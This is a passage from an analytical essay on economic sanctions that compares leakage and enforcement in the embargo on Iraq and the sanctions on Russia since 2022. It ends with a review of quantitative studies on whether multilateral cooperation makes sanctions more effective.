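An embargo this complete was expensive for Iraq's neighbours. In his paper on multilateral sanctions, Drezner mentions side payments to Jordan, Turkey and other frontier states, and large debts that the American government forgave to win support. He thinks one advantage of working through an international organisation is that it can channel such payments to wavering governments.

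Compensation must cover the trade a neighbour gives up and also outweigh the premium the target offers. The states imposing the embargo must keep paying it for as long as the embargo lasts, which in Iraq's case was nearly thirteen years.

The states imposing the embargo found it cheaper to let Iraq's neighbours trade. Article 50 of the United Nations Charter allows a state that suffers special economic problems from enforcing sanctions to consult the Security Council. Jordan used it to ask repeatedly for permission to import Iraqi oil. The requests went to the 661 Committee, named after the resolution that imposed the embargo. Each Council member had a diplomat on the committee, and any one of them could block a decision. The committee "took note" of Jordan's intention without approving or refusing it, and Jordan went on to buy nearly $6 billion of oil.

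Letting a state trade with the target saves the senders the money they would spend on debt relief, but unlike debt relief, it also supplies the target. Jordan paid Iraq largely in goods, and the Security Council made no real effort to check what Jordan was sending.

When Turkey asked for the same permission in 1996, the committee put off its answer for several years and then dropped the matter from its agenda. Oil kept crossing the northern border without inspection.

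### How the trade grew back

Until 1996 Iraq could legally sell almost no oil except a small amount to Jordan. The Oil-for-Food programme then let it sell oil to pay for approved civilian goods, with buyers paying into an account that the United Nations controlled. These sales brought in about $64 billion by 2003. The programme's inspectors checked only its own cargoes and had no instructions to inspect other lorries that passed them.

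The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated what Iraq earned outside the rules.

| Illicit income ($ million) | Before the programme | During the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sold to Jordan | 2,600 | 3,377 |
| Oil sold to Syria | – | 3,132 |
| Oil sold to Turkey | – | 807 |
| Oil sold to Egypt | – | 45 |
| Other oil trade across the borders | – | 1,030 |
| Surcharges on legal oil sales | – | 229 |
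| Kickbacks on legal imports | – | 1,583 |
| Total | 2,600 | 10,203 |

The oil available for smuggling rose from 17 million barrels in 1991 to 152 million in 2002, when it was about a quarter of the oil Iraq could have exported. Much of the increase came from Syria. In 1996 the Council had refused Iraq's request to export through the old Syrian pipeline. The two governments signed a trade agreement in 2000 and reopened the pipeline that November. Newspapers reported it widely, but the 661 Committee could not agree even to send Syria a letter of inquiry. Syria joined the Council in 2002, which allowed it to block any investigation of itself.

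The committee tolerated some leaks and not others for political reasons. The United States accepted the trade with Jordan and Turkey, which were its friends, but objected to Syria's, while Russia and France resisted action against Syria. In mid-2001 Britain and the United States tried to bring all the border trade under control, but failed because China, France, Russia and Iraq's neighbours opposed them. The neighbours might have accepted such controls ten years earlier in return for compensation, but by 2001 they were used to trading freely. Enforcement worked better at sea, where the navies and Iran's cooperation reduced smuggling, although there was one large episode in early 2003.

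The neighbours also bought the oil at a discount. By the inquiry's figures, Iraq earned about $13 a barrel outside the programme and nearly $19 inside it. The comparison is rough because some of the barrels counted as available may never have left Iraq. If all of them did, the discount was worth about $3.6 billion to the buyers over the life of the programme. Paying the neighbours to comply would have cost the senders more than that, because the neighbours also profited from the goods they sold to Iraq.

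Iraq also made money inside the programme. From late 2000 it demanded ten to fifty cents a barrel from companies that bought its oil, on top of the official price. Some paid in cash at Iraqi embassies, and the embassy in Moscow alone took in more than $52 million. Britain and the United States responded by holding back the official price until after a cargo had been loaded, so buyers could no longer count on a margin to cover the surcharge. Companies bought less oil, and Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002. Legal sales had fallen by a third since 2000. If the new pricing caused even a tenth of that fall, it cost the relief fund more than Iraq had made from the surcharge.

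Kickbacks on imports brought in seven times as much. A company selling $1 million of goods to Iraq would bill for $1.1 million, collect the full amount from the United Nations account and pass $100,000 back to an Iraqi ministry. The company lost nothing, and the government turned its own frozen oil money into cash it could spend freely. The Indian magazine Frontline, citing the inquiry's final volume, reports that 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers paid kickbacks. United Nations staff sent the committee at least seventy reports of suspicious prices in 2001 and 2002, but its members seem to have held up only one contract.

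This illicit income, about $12.8 billion in total, replaced only an estimated 5% to 7% of the oil revenue that Iraq lost to sanctions. Drezner (2022), in *How not to sanction*, cites an estimate by the political scientist Meghan O'Sullivan that the loss was between $175 billion and $250 billion. But the illicit income went to the government, which, according to MERIP's *Sanctioning Iraq* (2000), used its much reduced resources to benefit itself and the groups it favoured.

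### Kuwait

The embargo had been in place for only five months when an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991. Iraq had by then lost nearly all its trade but still held Kuwait. Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, the economists who had compiled the best-known data on sanctions, had told Congress in December 1990 that the embargo would force Iraq to withdraw but might need more than a year. The war began before their prediction could be fully tested.

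In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two strategic islands. Drezner writes in his book that Iraq refused to surrender any territory, but he records the offer in his paper on multilateral sanctions. Hundreds of thousands of foreign troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia at the time, so the offer may have owed more to them than to the embargo. The coalition had easily recruited nearly every government around the principle that no state may annex another. Letting Iraq keep the islands would have abandoned that principle, so the coalition had little room to bargain and could not accept the offer.

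Drezner compares Iraq with Israel. From 1991 the United States pressed Israel to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories by withholding guarantees for $10 billion in loans. It acted alone, made no threat of force and imposed a far smaller cost than the embargo imposed on Iraq. Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused, but he lost the June 1992 election and his successor agreed to a freeze. Drezner argues that a government gives way more easily to a friend because an enemy is likely to return with another demand, which the government would then face with less territory, fewer weapons or a weaker reputation.

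Israel also faced much smaller demands than Iraq, and its voters could replace the leader who refused them. Whichever explanation is right, near-full participation in the embargo determined how much Iraq lost, but Saddam Hussein could still prefer that loss to backing down.

### Disarmament

After the war the Council said it would keep the embargo in place until Iraq revealed its weapons programmes, recognised the border with Kuwait and paid reparations. Disarmament went much further than most people realised at the time. Inspectors accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 banned Scud missiles, destroyed 480,000 litres of chemical agent and demolished the main biological weapons plant. The forces that invaded in 2003 found none of the stockpiles they had expected.

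Lopez and Cortright give the sanctions much of the credit for Iraq's acceptance of weapons monitoring. The Security Council ordered permanent monitoring of Iraqi industry in October 1991. Iraq resisted, and in 1992 its leaders told officials that they wanted a promise of sanctions relief first, but in November 1993 they gave in without one. Rolf Ekeus, the chief inspector, described the sanctions as the stick that sustained his work for almost the whole time. Drezner's 1999 book, however, argues that Iraq gave way only when a military threat accompanied the sanctions. American missiles had struck Baghdad in June 1993, five months before Iraq accepted monitoring, so the timing fits either explanation.

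The case for the embargo is stronger on keeping weapons out. Iraq's military spending fell from more than $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s, though a defeated army with no oil income would have spent less anyway. In August 1995 a tip from Israeli intelligence led the CIA to 115 missile gyroscopes on their way through Jordan. An embargo that leaked oil could still stop most of the goods that mattered for weapons, because few factories made missile parts and several intelligence services were watching them, whereas any lorry driver could sell diesel across the border.

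Iraq never got credit for disarming, partly because it did not want others to know it had. Drezner's 2022 article reports a consensus that Saddam Hussein found it useful for his rivals to think he still had the weapons. He also had little reason to expect a reward. The Council had promised to lift the sanctions once Iraq disarmed, but the United States blocked even a statement acknowledging partial compliance, and American officials hoped the hardship would lead Iraqi generals to overthrow Saddam. Inspectors left in December 1998, and for four years outsiders could not verify what remained.

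### The harm to civilians

Ordinary Iraqis suffered most of the harm. The price of a family's monthly food rose more than 250-fold in the first five years. The bombing contributed too, having wrecked much more of Iraq's infrastructure than American officials admitted (*The Gulf War's Afterlife*, 2021). The Iraqi government also delayed relief. The second volume of the Independent Inquiry Committee's report describes failed talks in 1992 and 1993 on selling oil for food, and Iraq's rejection in 1995 of the plan it accepted a year later.

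The most famous figure for the harm done by the sanctions is probably wrong. In 1995 two researchers who had taken part in a survey of Baghdad, which a United Nations agency ran with the Iraqi authorities, wrote to the *Lancet* that the sanctions had killed 567,000 children. In 1999 UNICEF reported that child mortality had more than doubled in ten years, but later surveys did not find this rise. The demographer Tim Dyson concluded in 2009 that the UNICEF data suffered from "massive and deliberate fabrication", and in 2017 he and Valeria Cetorelli argued that the Iraqi government had manipulated the surveys to inflate the number of deaths.

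Drezner accepts their finding that infant mortality did not change significantly, although his 1999 book had reported a sevenfold increase. Lopez and Cortright's 2004 reference to hundreds of thousands of preventable child deaths also predates the challenge. The finding on infant mortality does not mean that Iraqis were unharmed. A study for the Volcker inquiry found that Oil-for-Food had kept nutrition and health at minimal standards, a poor result for a country that had been fairly prosperous.

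Because of the false numbers, much of the world came to believe that the United States and Britain were killing children, and other governments became less willing to enforce the embargo. Iraq thus weakened the embargo partly with false statistics, whereas the Soviet Union had weakened the grain embargo by paying Argentina a premium. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, later cited the 567,000 deaths as a reason to invade.

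### The fall of the government

Removing Saddam Hussein was never a formal condition for lifting the sanctions, and they did not bring it about. Drezner thought in 1999 that they had, if anything, strengthened him. By late 2002 the Bush administration had lost faith in the embargo, largely because other Security Council members were so eager to resume trade with Iraq. An American-led invasion overthrew Saddam's government in the spring of 2003.

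Lopez and Cortright think the administration gave up on the embargo just as it was becoming sustainable. In May 2002 the Council freed most civilian trade and kept a strict ban on arms, which removed the main complaint against the sanctions and brought France, Russia and China back into agreement. But the reform did not stop cash from flowing to Iraq. Lopez and Cortright call shutting the Syrian pipeline an obvious and feasible next step, although Syria was then on the committee that would have had to order the shutdown.

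## Sanctions on Russia since 2022

The Security Council ordered the embargoes of Rhodesia and Iraq, but it has ordered none against Russia, which is a permanent member and can veto any resolution. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the governments that wanted to punish it had to organise the sanctions themselves, and a country that went on trading with Russia broke no UN order. Russia's economy was also far larger than Iraq's or Rhodesia's. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) puts Russia's output in 2021 at $1.8 trillion, making it the eleventh largest economy in the world.

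### Who joined and who stayed out

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) lists twelve jurisdictions that restrict exports to Russia: the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. They make up most of the rich industrial world. China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did not join them.

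Most of the EU's early measures were in place by mid-March 2022. They banned sales of arms, advanced electronics, machinery, aircraft parts and luxury goods, purchases of Russian coal, steel and wood, and many dealings with Russia's central bank. By December 2022 the export bans covered 2,182 of the roughly 5,400 categories in customs statistics, though often only in part. For example, exporters could no longer sell champagne to Russians but could still sell them prosecco. Many Western firms also left Russia voluntarily.

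The list has grown ever since. EU governments adopted their 21st package on 23 July 2026, adding 218 people and organisations, the most in four years, according to 24.hu's *Elfogadta az EU az Oroszország elleni 21. szankciós csomagot* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026), a press release of 16 November, announced sanctions on another 12 people and 101 organisations for financing the war or helping Russia's tankers. A week later the European Commission proposed another package, covering banks, cryptocurrency, refineries, soldiers and athletes, according to Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package* (2026). UA.News' *The EU has imposed sanctions on Russian oil refineries* (2026) reports that Britain was the first country to sanction all ten of Russia's largest oil producers.

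The sanctioning states have not stopped their own trade with Russia either. *Sanctions restrictions in the energy sector* (2026), a Ukrainian monitoring report, says that the EU gave final approval in January 2026 to rules that phase out Russian gas by 2027. *Σε ποιους τομείς της ρωσικής οικονομίας στοχεύει το 21ο πακέτο κυρώσεων* (2026), from the Greek outlet Newsit, reports that the July package lets European shipping companies, including Greek ones, carry Russian liquefied gas to other countries for another year.

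### Goods that vanished on the way to Kyrgyzstan

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers have to use other countries' export records to estimate what it imports. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022) adds up the records of 38 countries that used to account for 80% of Russia's trade.

In 2022 and 2023, European and American exports to Kyrgyzstan rose almost sevenfold against their earlier trend, and exports to Armenia rose 2.6 times, according to JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve*. Both countries belong to a customs union with Russia, as does Kazakhstan, so goods can move on to Russia with very few checks. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* describes the rerouting as massive but notes that the evidence is circumstantial. For example, Kyrgyz shops might have been buying goods directly from Europe that they used to buy from Russian wholesalers.

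Chupilkin and colleagues estimate the effect of the sanctions by making three comparisons at once, a method called triple differencing. They compare exports before and after the sanctions, exports to Russia's neighbours with exports to the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods with other goods. Suppose that EU exports of ball bearings to Kyrgyzstan triple while exports of shampoo double, and that both grow by 10% everywhere else. Growing Kyrgyz demand could explain the doubling, but it would not easily explain why bearing exports ended up 50% higher than if they had also doubled. The method attributes that extra 50% to the sanctions.

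EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by about 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. The gap opened in April 2022, and there was no sign of one before the war. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that new supply routes took two to four months to emerge.

The economists also compare the sellers' records with the buyers'. If Austria records a shipment to Armenia, Armenia should record its arrival, and before 2022 the two figures were nearly identical for a typical product. In 2022 the ratio of recorded arrivals to recorded departures fell by more than 40 percentage points in the three countries. More than $2 billion of goods went missing each year in 2022 and 2023, about half of the unusual exports. Lorries from Europe normally reach these countries by driving through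 Russia, and many loads evidently stayed there. The effect was about a tenth as large for neighbours outside the customs union, plausibly because border posts there record whether goods have left Russia.

Rerouting replaced little of the lost trade. The extra exports to the three countries, including the goods that never arrived, came to about 10% of the fall in direct sales of sanctioned goods to Russia. A later version, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), puts the share below 10% overall but above 50% for many individual products. This is consistent with the Brookings account, because a flow that is enormous for Kyrgyzstan can be small for Russia. The average may still understate how much rerouting helped Russia's arms industry, because an arms factory needs particular parts, and some of those may be among the products that got through.

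The estimate also leaves out the largest trading hubs. JAMnews reports that imports of European and American goods rose by $55.5 billion in Turkey and $35.6 billion in the Emirates during the first two years of the war. Both countries import so much for themselves that nobody can tell how much went on to Russia, whereas a billion dollars of rerouted goods would stand out in Kyrgyzstan's figures. For this reason, Risinger and Hilgenstock decline to blame evasion for the growth in shipments to Turkey, the Emirates or Hong Kong. The 10% is therefore better read as a minimum for total rerouting.

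The EU responded in February 2023 by banning exporters from sending dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, across Russia to third countries. In June it extended the ban to industrial goods. The unusual exports then began to shrink, and the missing trade in dual-use goods declined somewhat compared with other goods. Chupilkin and colleagues think growing fear of American penalties on middlemen also contributed. The excess was still sizeable at the end of 2023. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* cites a later report that some flows of war-critical goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025.

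### What China charges

Direct sales from China filled far more of the gap. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan keep a common list of 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry most needs, including computer chips, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that China's share of Russia's imports of these goods rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. The coalition used to supply more than half but now sells almost none directly. Russia's total imports of listed goods fell by more than half in value and have not recovered, even though its arms factories now need more of them.

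Chinese suppliers replaced some goods much better than others. They took over nearly all of the coalition's former sales of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. In parts for radar and display equipment, China's share rose from 39% to 81%, but only because other sellers left, and the value of its sales fell by more than half. Hong Kong replaced the coalition as a supplier of processors and some other chips, though Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of those chips are still coalition products shipped by a longer route. Something similar happened with machine tools. The Insider, a Russian investigative site, reports that shipments from China to Russia of tools made by the Japanese firm Tsugami grew roughly 150-fold between 2021 and 2024.

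A study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the median price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, compares this with a 9% rise for sanctioned goods from other countries. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) describes the 9% as the rise in China's prices for other customers. On either reading, Russia's position with its main supplier got much worse. The 87% increase is well above the roughly 15% that the cost formula gives when half of a target's suppliers withdraw and the rest keep their old prices.

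A rise in the value of trade can make sanctions look less effective than they are. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76%, but the quantity fell by 13%. Russia was therefore getting fewer bearings and paying about twice as much for each one (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02). Turkish sellers also charged Russia 25% to 55% more for sanctioned goods than they charged elsewhere.

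Risinger and Hilgenstock measure the level of prices and get a much larger number. By 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more for listed goods than China's other customers paid, or four times the price. Some of that gap existed before the war, perhaps because Russian firms bought better versions of the goods. The premium Russia paid over world prices, across all its suppliers, stayed below 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be right if China normally sells below the world price. If a part costs $1 in China and $3 on the world market, a Russian buyer who pays $4 is paying 300% over the first price and 33% over the second. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they treat outliers and units, and add that the premium over world prices seems to have declined recently.

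China can charge Russia so much because Russia needs the trade far more. Ma, citing the consultancy Capital Economics, reports that China supplies 50% of Russia's goods imports, while Russia buys 3% of China's exports. Fear of Western sanctions also makes Chinese suppliers reluctant to be seen helping, and Capital Economics found little sign that they were expanding their supply chains inside Russia.

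Shipping the goods to Russia has also become more expensive. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, which is not a neutral source, says that sending a container by rail from Suzhou to Moscow cost about $4,300 in July 2025 and about $9,000 a year later. The service also says, according to ArmyInform's *«No-Limits Friendship» at Triple the Price* (2026), that new Chinese export rules require sellers to disclose a product's actual manufacturer, which hinders Russian firms' grey schemes.

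### A price cap on oil

Oil needed a different kind of sanction, because losing Russia's exports would have sharply raised world prices for the senders too. So when the EU stopped buying Russian crude that arrived by sea, in December 2022, the G7 group of rich democracies let other countries go on buying it. Western firms could ship, insure or finance the oil only if the buyer paid no more than a fixed price, at first $60 a barrel. The senders wanted India and China to keep buying but pay less. The discount rewarded outsiders, so the senders did not need to give them the kind of compensation Iraq's neighbours had asked for.

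The price cap binds only those who need Western services. Russia therefore assembled a "shadow fleet" of tankers that sail without Western insurance, often under the flags of countries that supervise them loosely. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Kyiv School of Economics Institute, 2026) reports that Equatorial Guinea has overtaken Oman as the fleet's third-largest flag, and that Russia was exporting around 5.4 million barrels of crude and fuel a day by sea. *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025 tankers with the usual Western liability cover carried only 26% of the crude but 81% of the refined fuel.

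Governments responded by blacklisting the ships, and the EU's list alone reached 673 in July 2026. Dodonov and colleagues report that 140 of the 621 tankers on at least one government's list in December 2025 still loaded Russian oil that month. This monthly count makes the listings look more effective than they are, because a tanker takes around two months to go from the Baltic to India and back, and so loads only every second month. Perhaps two or three hundred of the listed ships were still at work.

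In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, raised oil prices worldwide. The cap follows the market price and would have risen too, but the EU froze it until July 2027, at just over $40 a barrel by Newsit's account. Charter'97's *Prices For Russian Oil Have Plummeted* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Urals, Russia's main export blend, averaged about $72 over the year. At such prices Western insurers could lawfully cover hardly any Urals shipments.

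### Who gets the discount

In the first week of November 2026, Urals crude sold at Baltic ports for $65.63 a barrel, $31 below Brent, the North Sea benchmark. This was the widest gap since April 2023. *Конкуренция разогнала дисконты* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, also reports that the same blend cost $94.38 delivered to western India, only $2.25 below Brent. The Indian refiner therefore kept $2.25 of the $31 discount. The other $28.75 was spent on getting the oil there and went mostly to shipowners. If Russians own some of the ships, part of that money went back to Russians. In Shandong, China, Urals sold for $18 more than Brent futures.

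Voloshin (2026), in *Holding its ground*, concludes that the sanctions failed to push Russian crude off the world market but widened its discount to around $25 a barrel. Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports were shipping about 2.3 million barrels a day in early November, part of which may have been Kazakh. On that volume, the discount costs about $57 million a day, or $21 billion a year. That is roughly an eighth of Russia's oil revenue at the July 2026 rate, which Dodonov and colleagues put at $13.8 billion a month.

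The figure is probably higher than the cost of the sanctions. The tanker shortage and the war risk made shipping more expensive for other exporters too, and Urals sold a little below Brent even before the war. But the embargo did add to shipping costs, because much of this oil used to make a short trip to European refineries and now has to go to Asia.

### Secondary sanctions

Secondary sanctions make outsiders choose between dealing with the target and dealing with the country imposing the sanctions. American secondary sanctions work mainly through banks. A foreign bank that handles dollars needs an account at an American bank, and the US government can have that account closed.

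Suppose a bank in Istanbul earns $2 million a year from Russian payments and $200 million from business that needs dollars. If losing its dollar account would cost it one year of that business, the Russian payments are worth the risk only if the yearly chance of being caught and cut off is below 1%. If the loss were permanent, the threshold would be lower. A small bank with no dollar business doesn't face this risk, so Russian payments tend to move to such banks.

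In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorised these penalties against foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's military industry. Banks seem to have been cautious before that. Chupilkin and colleagues, whose data end in that month, found much less rerouting in products whose sellers usually rely on banks to guarantee payment. After the order, the Moscow Times quoted a source close to the Russian government as saying that China sometimes stops payments. The effect on prices is hard to find. Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China, although it later kept climbing. Banks may have blocked some deals, which would reduce quantities without changing the price of the deals that went through.

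The EU has also restricted trade with third countries. In July 2026 it restricted exports to 51 more organisations, including firms in China, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and the Emirates that it accuses of helping Russia get around the bans. It also restricted dealings with a Kyrgyz bank connected to Russia's payment-messaging network, three other banks outside Russia, and 14 cryptocurrency platforms. According to Newsit, the EU can now ban transactions with refineries in third countries that process Russian crude. In November the EU added companies in the Emirates, China, the Seychelles and Oman that buy Russian fuel to the list, according to Report's *EU Council imposes additional sanctions against 12 individuals, 101 entities* (2026). Nobody has yet measured how much trade these rules have stopped, except for the transit bans.

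### Rosneft and Lukoil

The sharpest test came on 22 October 2025, when the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, with effect from 21 November. Buyers in India and China now risked American penalties for trade that the price cap was designed to allow. Dodonov and colleagues' monthly figures show what followed.

| Month | Oil export revenue ($ billion) | Crude on Western-insured tankers | Fuel on Western-insured tankers |
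|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.4 | 26% | 81% |
| November 2025 | 11.0 | 21% | 66% |
| December 2025 | 11.4 | 24% | 74% |
| January 2026 | 11.1 | 20% | 74% |

Dodonov and colleagues note that November's revenue was the lowest since the start of the war. The volume shipped by sea fell by 7.2% that month, then rose by 15% in December to about 7% above October's level. December's revenue was still some $1.5 billion below October's, so Russia was earning about 17% less per barrel, partly because world prices were falling. The measures disrupted the flow of oil for roughly a month and probably lowered its price for longer.

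Indian buyers reacted most. Reliance, a large refiner, announced in November that one of its two refineries at Jamnagar would stop taking Russian crude, according to S&P Global (2026). An EU ban on fuel made from Russian crude, due in January, gave it a second reason. *India slips to 3rd spot in Russian fossil fuel imports*, a brief news summary from Inshorts, reports that India's purchases of Russian fuels fell from €3.3 billion in November to €2.3 billion in December.

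The retreat did not last. Kommersant's figures imply that India was importing about 2.1 million barrels of Russian crude a day in September 2026, when Gulf oil was scarce, more than in October 2025. In October 2026 India's imports of Russian crude fell by two thirds as Gulf supplies returned, while China's rose by 20%. The finance director of Bharat Petroleum, an Indian state company, explained that Russian oil had become expensive to ship and that Middle Eastern producers were making better offers. India's refiners had obeyed the threat when they could easily buy elsewhere.

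### Separate payment systems

A common objection to secondary sanctions is that they encourage outsiders to do without the dollar. Each threat gives a bank in Shanghai or Dubai another reason to build channels that Washington cannot close, which will weaken later sanctions. Some evidence supports this. Chupilkin and colleagues cite their earlier finding that trade under sanctions moved from dollar to renminbi invoices. Russia's messaging network, the Kyrgyz bank attached to it and the cryptocurrency platforms are also such channels.

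The new channels are small beside the dollar system, but Clayton and colleagues' argument about rival providers implies that even a small alternative would weaken American leverage. The channels also have drawbacks for Russia. A Russian importer who pays in renminbi still depends on Chinese banks, and the large banks have dollar business to protect. Russia has replaced its dependence on many Western suppliers and banks with dependence on one country, China, which charges it several times the normal price.

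### Whether leakage defeated the sanctions

Those who think leakage defeated the sanctions can point to Russia's fossil fuel exports, which earned €754 million a day in October 2026, the most since December 2022 (Wickenden, 2026, *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). In July, Russia was shipping a near-record 4.2 million barrels of crude a day. The war was in its fifth year, and Ukrainian authorities were still regularly finding Western components in Russian weapons.

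The other view is that the sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia without ending it. Russia's imports of war-critical goods fell by more than half, it pays far more for those it still gets, and it sells its oil at a discount. The Insider's *Скидки на российскую нефть достигли максимума с 2023 года* reports that the federal budget's oil and gas income in the first nine months of 2026 was 17% lower than a year before.

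Neither income figure is good evidence about the effect of sanctions. Crude revenue rose by 19% in October while the volume rose by only 6%, so most of the gain came from the high world prices that followed the fighting in the Middle East. Within a month the price of Urals crude at Russian ports had fallen by about 30%. The drop in budget income was partly due to a stronger rouble and lower production. Ukrainian attacks on refineries also cut Russia's fuel exports to a record low of about a million barrels a day in July.

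The figures on machinery and electronics are better evidence because they compare sanctioned goods with others or Russia with other buyers. They support the second view. Leakage let Russia keep its arms factories running, but it replaced only part of the lost supply, and at high prices. *What are EU sanctions against Russia?*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the aim as weakening Russia's ability to wage the war, and by that standard the export controls have had some success.

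It is much harder to say whether a tighter coalition would have ended the war. Iraq had not left Kuwait after five months of an embargo that cost it far more than the sanctions have cost Russia. Full participation by India and China would have hurt Russia badly, but it would also have taken several million barrels of oil a day off the world market, which the price cap was meant to avoid.

Russia's government may also doubt that concessions would bring relief from sanctions, or hope to get relief without making any. The United States has suggested that Europe resume buying Russian gas as part of talks on a ceasefire. UA.News' *The EU has approved a new package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that the European Commission refused and does not plan to lift the sanctions until the war is completely over.

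## What studies of many sanctions find about multilateral support

Comparing Italy, Rhodesia, Iraq and Russia cannot show how much participation matters, because the four cases differ in almost everything else too. Political scientists have therefore coded hundreds of sanctions and looked for patterns. The first results suggested that sanctions with more senders win fewer concessions, the opposite of what most of them expected. When Drezner reviewed the literature in 2000, at least four studies had found the least cooperation in the most successful cases, and none had found a significant link between more cooperation and success.

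If that was right, governments were wasting a lot of effort. The Clinton administration, for example, had spent more than a year trying to persuade the Security Council to sanction North Korea. Later work suggests the claim was only partly right, and much of the disagreement comes from which sanctions researchers count and how they define success.

### What the datasets count

Nearly all the early tests used one collection of case studies, whose third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), has 174. Each case is scored out of four on how far the target did what the sender wanted, and out of four on how much the sanctions contributed to that. The two scores are multiplied, and a result of 9 or more out of 16 counts as a success.

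Drezner, who used an earlier edition, keeps only the first mark. On that mark alone, a target that makes a full diplomatic apology scores higher than one that partly stops an invasion. He therefore adds a second measure, concession size, which runs from 0 to 4 and accounts for how much the sender demanded. Giving in completely to a minor demand scores 3, and so does a major concession on a major demand.

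*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a much larger collection, known as TIES, of 1,412 cases that researchers found by searching news archives. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened to in the other 567. Almost half of the cases are pure trade disputes. The coders record whether the target gave in, the sender gave in, the two sides settled or nothing happened, and whether this came before or after the sanctions began. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) counts a case as a success if the target gave in even partly or the two sides negotiated a settlement, so a compromise over steel tariffs counts the same as the withdrawal of an army.

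The third collection is *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, the source of the counts by Felbermayr and colleagues. Its third release covers 1950 to 2022 and was the first to mark which sanctions were multilateral. The database grades outcomes from failure to total success, with a separate category for negotiated settlements.

### Drezner's test

Drezner's main test covers 110 cases between 1914 and 1990. His source sorts them into four levels of cooperation, which he checks against trade statistics. The last column of the table uses the cost formula for goods from the opening section ($\sigma=6$), with the share of the target's trade as a rough stand-in for the share of its supply.

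| Cooperation with the lead sender | Cases | Share of target's trade held by all senders | Implied rise in target's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18.0% | 4% |
| Minor | 24 | 20.3% | 5% |
| Modest | 15 | 38.2% | 10% |
| Significant | 10 | 56.2% | 18% |

Even "significant" cooperation covers little more than half of the target's trade on average, while the formula gives a 58% rise in costs at a participation share of 90%. The trade shares are also upper limits, because they measure the senders' normal trade with the target, and most sanctions stop only part of that. So the test compares lone senders with middling coalitions and provides little evidence about nearly complete ones. The coalition against Iraq came closest to complete, but Drezner drops cases that ended in military force from some of his tests.

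He uses an ordered probit, a model that gives each case a hidden score. The higher the score, the likelier a large concession. Let $c$ be the level of cooperation, from 1 (none) to 4 (significant), and let $m$ be 1 if an international organisation called for or approved the sanctions and 0 if not. Compared with a sender acting alone, his estimates for concession size change the score by

$$-0.594\,(c-1)+m\,(0.915\,c-1.396).$$

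Without an organisation's support, each extra step of cooperation lowers the score by 0.594. With that support, each step raises the score by 0.915 − 0.594 = 0.321. But a sender with an organisation's support and no partners scores 1.396 − 0.915 = 0.481 lower than a sender with neither. The estimate of 1.396 is not statistically significant, so the true gap may be much smaller or absent.

To turn scores into chances, suppose a lone sender has a 30% chance of winning a major concession. The model then gives these chances.

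| Cooperation | No organisation: change in score | Chance | With an organisation: change in score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | −0.48 | 16% |
| Minor | −0.59 | 13% | −0.16 | 25% |
| Modest | −1.19 | 4% | +0.16 | 36% |
| Significant | −1.78 | 1% | +0.48 | 48% |

Organised cooperation brings larger concessions than acting alone only at the top two levels, and the difference at the third is small. By the simpler measure of success, it does better only at the fourth.

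The table understates how well coalitions do, because the model treats the target's economic loss as a separate factor. It estimates the effect of cooperation with the loss held constant, although the main point of having partners is to increase the loss. On average the target lost about 1% of its national product when a sender acted alone, 3.3% under significant cooperation without an organisation and 3.7% with one. Each percentage point adds 0.206 to the score. Including these larger losses raises the organised coalition's chance from 48% to about 70%. The unorganised coalition's chance rises from 1% to 3%, which is still very low.

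That poor result rests on very few cases. Drezner gives the target's average loss at each level for cases with an organisation, cases without one and all cases together, so we can estimate roughly how many of each there were. At the top level, the averages of 3.73% with an organisation and 3.27% without one combine to 3.59% only if about seven of the ten cases had an organisation behind them. The same calculation gives twelve out of fifteen at the modest level, and 23 cases with an organisation across all four levels, close to Drezner's own count of 24.

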